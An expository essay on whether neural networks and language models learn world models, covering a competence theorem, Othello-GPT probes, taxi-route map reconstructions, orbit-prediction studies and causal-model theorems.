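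The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not how the system stores that information or whether any part of the system uses it. Richens and colleagues claim no more than this when they call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model.

Defenders of language models can reply that no such table could exist. Ten tilts of a cup can produce 1,024 sequences of falls and non-falls, and an observer can ask the agent to choose between any set of these sequences and the rest. That gives 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, goals about a single cup, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real agent that met the standard on all of these goals would have to compute its answers from something much smaller than a table.

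But the proof uses only a tiny share of these goals. The eleven rows above are enough to recover the probability of one transition. Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 possible transitions. A table of the right first moves would need 22,000 rows, eleven for each transition, plus some instructions for returning to each starting state. This table would be small enough to store on a phone, and we could recover an accurate transition function from it, but it would be useless for most other goals. To infer compact storage from competence, we have to assume competence at far more goals than the proof requires.

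Another way is to assume more about the agent. Nayebi considers agents whose regret approaches zero and that store no more distinctions than they need. Any two such agents must make the same distinctions wherever these affect a decision, although they may label them differently. A table that stores unnecessary distinctions violates the second assumption, so this result does not cover it.

### Four further demands

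Critics who reject the table might want any of four things that it lacks.

| Demand | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | The system stores the state and the rules of change in much less space than a list of cases | Researchers can read the state from its activations, and it handles far more cases than it could have memorized |
| Coherence | Its answers all fit one consistent map, not many local rules | Different routes to the same state lead to the same predictions |
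| Causal content | It has the direction of cause and effect right | It predicts correctly after somebody changes the environment |
| Use | Its choices depend on the stored model | Editing the stored model changes its actions to match |

One experiment can test several of these at once. Suppose engineers want an agent to act as if cups fell 30% of the time instead of 70%. If the agent plans with a transition function, they can change one number, and every choice about cups will change with it. If it uses the table, they have to rewrite the rows for k = 3 to 6 and the corresponding rows for every other goal that involves cups. If one small edit changes many choices in the right way, the system has a compact model and uses it.

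### The board inside Othello-GPT

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues made an edit of this kind to Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. They first trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. They then changed the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board position, and the network predicted moves that suited the new position. A network that merely stored an answer for each list of moves would not respond this way, so the experiment is evidence of both compactness and use, at least for a small network trained on only one game.

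Richens and colleagues have two reservations about such experiments. First, researchers train most probes on labeled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Second, they argue that the reasoning risks being circular, because expecting sensible behavior after an edit means assuming that the agent copes well with interventions, which nearly amounts to assuming a causal model from the start. The second reservation seems weaker for Othello-GPT, because the experimenters observed the moves changing to suit the new board and did not have to assume that they would.

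Probe results also depend on how researchers describe the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, mention that Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they described the Othello board from the perspective of the player about to move rather than by disc color. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong description.

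Training data also matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of Othello-GPT that looked about equally good on the usual tests of whether predicted moves are legal and whether a probe can read the board. The version trained on championship games did poorly on two further tests. It usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and it soon produced illegal games when the experimenters replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on computer-generated games did well on both of these further tests.

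Large language models hold some facts about the real world in a similarly readable form. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, could estimate the locations of places and the dates of events. This supports compactness. But a map of fixed locations contains no actions, and a probe's ability to read a coordinate does not show that the model uses it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts the findings about game boards and coordinates, yet describes transformers, the type of network behind language models, as "often reactive rather than truly predictive." The studies it cites on transformers' failures date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models.

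### A map of Manhattan

A neural network can keep track of where it is and still lack a consistent map. To test whether networks learn such a map, Vafa and colleagues turned records of New York taxi trips into lists of directions. Each list gives a start, a destination and a series of turns through streets with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn, on either shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic, or random routes.

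Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, as a variant of Connect Four illustrates. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of possible positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. In both, the network counts as accepting a continuation of a route if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1%. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, so the same continuations are legal after both and the network should accept the same ones. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different situations, and if a continuation is legal after only one route, the network should accept it after that route but not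 after the other.

They also tested how the network handled detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal one and let it continue from there.

| Result | Shortest routes | With simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
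| Compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction test (share of differences found) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The two networks trained on shortest routes navigated almost perfectly without disruptions, but they nearly always failed when one turn in ten was random.

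Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's directions. Their algorithm added a false street only when a trip required one. The resulting maps included streets marked as running northwest that headed east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

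The most prominent map, however, comes from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours well and still completed 74% of its trips when three turns in four were random. An inconsistent map therefore does not always make a system fragile. The compression test is also strict, because the network fails on a pair of routes if the test finds a single continuation that it accepts after one route but not the other. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would be enough, although the network would almost never take it.

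Complete coherence may be too much to ask of any agent. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego, although it is west, and have no trouble traveling to either. Lu and colleagues argue that realistic agents are competent only in parts of their environment. They also prove that, outside the transitions for which an agent's competence is certified, any single consistent model an observer builds from its behavior must differ from the true dynamics. The strange map of Manhattan may be partly a result of combining many local competences into a single map. If so, the critics are still right that the network had local competences instead of one map.

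### Why the taxi networks do not refute the theorem

The competence theorem is consistent with the taxi networks, which reached their destinations with badly wrong maps. The theorem guarantees nothing for goals of depth 1, and "eventually reach the destination" is a single basic goal, so its depth is 1 however many turns the trip takes. The networks did more than repeat trips from their training data, since every pair of start and destination in the test was new. But they had only this one kind of task, and they did it well only as long as nobody interfered.

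An agent that met the standard at greater depth would have to get the map right. Suppose an observer offers it two alternatives, each tied to a different first move as in the cup example. Both involve going to a certain intersection and turning east, but one requires arriving at Park Avenue and the other requires arriving somewhere else. The same turn always leads to the same place, so only one of the alternatives is possible, and it can always be achieved. Any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to choose it. The observer would recover the street map without error by asking about every intersection, turn and outcome.

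The taxi networks cannot take such a question as input, because their prompts contain only a start and a destination. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. The theorem does imply that an agent with a wrong street map must fail on some deeper goals, and the failures on detours are consistent with this.

The comparison between the networks also suggests how a better map can arise. Shortest routes use a narrow selection of streets and turns, and a network can predict them well without learning what happens elsewhere. Random routes cover much more of the city. (Their training set was also far larger, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for shortest routes, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.)

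### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law explains falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems. The researchers then used an "inductive bias probe", which tests how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. If the network had organized its knowledge around the planets' positions, velocities and masses, it should quickly learn any simple quantity that depends on them. They retrained it on 100 small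 sets of such examples. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

They then trained it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. A simple method that worked from the true physical state recovered Newton's law every time.

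One might object that a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the mass can't be inferred from a list of positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their search for a formula by giving the network two correct force values for every test system, so that only the distance varied within each system.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to Othello. After further training to draw the board, networks often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. In other tasks, they tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Pretraining on Othello did not improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike, which was 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without it (1 is perfect).

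Their own transfer results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. When they trained the same type of network to report which color had more discs, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 75% of the time if it had not. Which color is ahead depends on the whole board, not only on the legal moves, so the pretrained network must have held a good deal of information about the board, even if it did not base its answers on that information when it learned new tasks from only 100 examples.

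### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to particular design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighboring positions had no more in common than any other two, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch, and it did so only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the token representations explained 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network cannot compute a force that depends on distance unless it represents distances accurately.

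Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated in its forecasts until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted better than the version that used tokens.

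What the model learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 means a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but not to fit an ellipse directly.

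The network with the longer memory made the more accurate forecasts, even though it had learned Kepler's model rather than Newton's. An ellipse is also compact and coherent, so a system can meet both of these demands and still miss the mechanism. The difference should matter when conditions change, for example if a passing star deflected the planet. An ellipse fitted to all 100 earlier positions would then give the wrong forecast, while a calculation from the two latest positions and the force could continue as before. Liu and colleagues expect only the Newtonian kind of model to cope with radically new situations, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it.

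The study weakens the inference from orbits to language models. It shows that the same general type of network can represent forces, and that some of the earlier failure came from dividing space into unrelated tokens. But its solar systems were simpler, with one planet and one fixed force constant. The researchers also knew which law they wanted the network to find and adjusted the network's memory to suit that law. Language models need a long memory for other reasons, so their developers cannot simply make the same adjustment.

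### Tests on large language models

All of these networks were small, and each learned a single subject. The 2024 taxi paper also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further statements after both in only 21% of cases. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53%. These models are now outdated, and none of them had reasoning training.

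The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the forces only as "outcomes" and asked for the missing ones. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's law, though they were simpler than those from the specialized network.

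These models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they either failed to recognize that it applied or failed to carry out the calculation. That supports the complaint that language models do not always use what they know. But the test required hundreds of numerical values in one answer, which takes demanding arithmetic. Asking the models to name the law behind the ten known values would have shown which failure occurred. A test of five solar systems on models from 2025 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

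Newer systems may meet some of the demands with written notes rather than in their activations. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote down rules while playing ARC-AGI-3. Such notes are compact, and anyone can check them for contradictions. An experimenter could test whether the system uses them by changing one rule and seeing whether its moves change accordingly. If they do, the notes also meet the demand that the system use its world model.

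Developers can also design a system to use a world model explicitly. Zhu describes agents such as WebDreamer, which use a world model as a separate simulator to predict what an action on a web page would do. If a system chooses its actions by comparing such predictions, its design shows that it uses the model, so researchers don't need to search the activations for evidence. It remains an open question whether the predictions are accurate and coherent.

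### Which variable is the cause

The demand for causal content is the one that the competence theorem comes closest to meeting, but the theorem leaves open how two things that change in the same step affect each other. Numbers make the earlier example of the falling cup and the jumping guest more precise. Suppose that after the waiter tilts the tray, both happen in 63% of cases, only the fall in 7%, only the jump in 3% and neither in 27%. Two different stories fit these figures:

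- The cup falls 70% of the time. A fall makes the guest jump 90% of the time, and otherwise the guest jumps 10% of the time.
- The guest jumps 66% of the time. A jump knocks the cup over about 95% of the time, and otherwise the cup falls about 21% of the time.

Both stories have the same transition function and the same best way to pursue any given goal. Richens and colleagues point out that almost no transition function settles this kind of question.

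The answer matters if the owner glues the cups to the trays. In the first story, the guest will then jump only 10% of the time, because nothing falls, while in the second the guest will still jump 66% of the time. An agent choosing between "the guest jumps" and "the guest stays seated" should therefore pick "stays seated" in the first story and "jumps" in the second, so we can tell from its choice which way it takes the causation to run.

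This idea underlies a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts successfully to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Nayebi notes that their result assumes a deterministic policy and a limit on the agent's worst-case regret. Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

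The size of the gap depends on what the agent can do. If the waiter can glue and unglue cups, the state has to record whether a cup is glued, and the transition function has to include how often the guest jumps when the waiter tilts a tray with a glued cup. Competence at goals that involve glued cups would then require information about that frequency. The competence theorem leaves open the effect of changes that the agent can never make or encounter in its original environment.

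The theorem's other causal gap concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if the waiter had acted differently. This gap arises only when the outcome depends partly on chance. Nayebi notes that it disappears when the current state and the action fully determine the next state. For example, an agent that has learned the street map of Manhattan correctly also knows where a driver would have ended up after a different turn.

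These distinctions matter for language models because of how they learn. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classifies them as implicit world models, which learn by prediction "without an explicit notion of action in the objective," whereas explicit world models learn mainly from actions and their outcomes. Records of which events usually occur together may not show which one causes the other, although text often states the cause outright, as in "the crash made her jump." Zhu reports that further training on records of actions and their results can improve a language model's predictions of an action's effects.

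LeCun's definition of a world model does not specify who intervenes. If only the agent's own actions count, meeting the competence theorem's conditions is enough to qualify as having a world model. If changes made by others also count, a language model would have to keep succeeding after someone else changed the rules of its environment. One could test this in a simulated restaurant by telling the model that the cups are now glued to the trays and checking whether it correctly revises its predictions about the guests.
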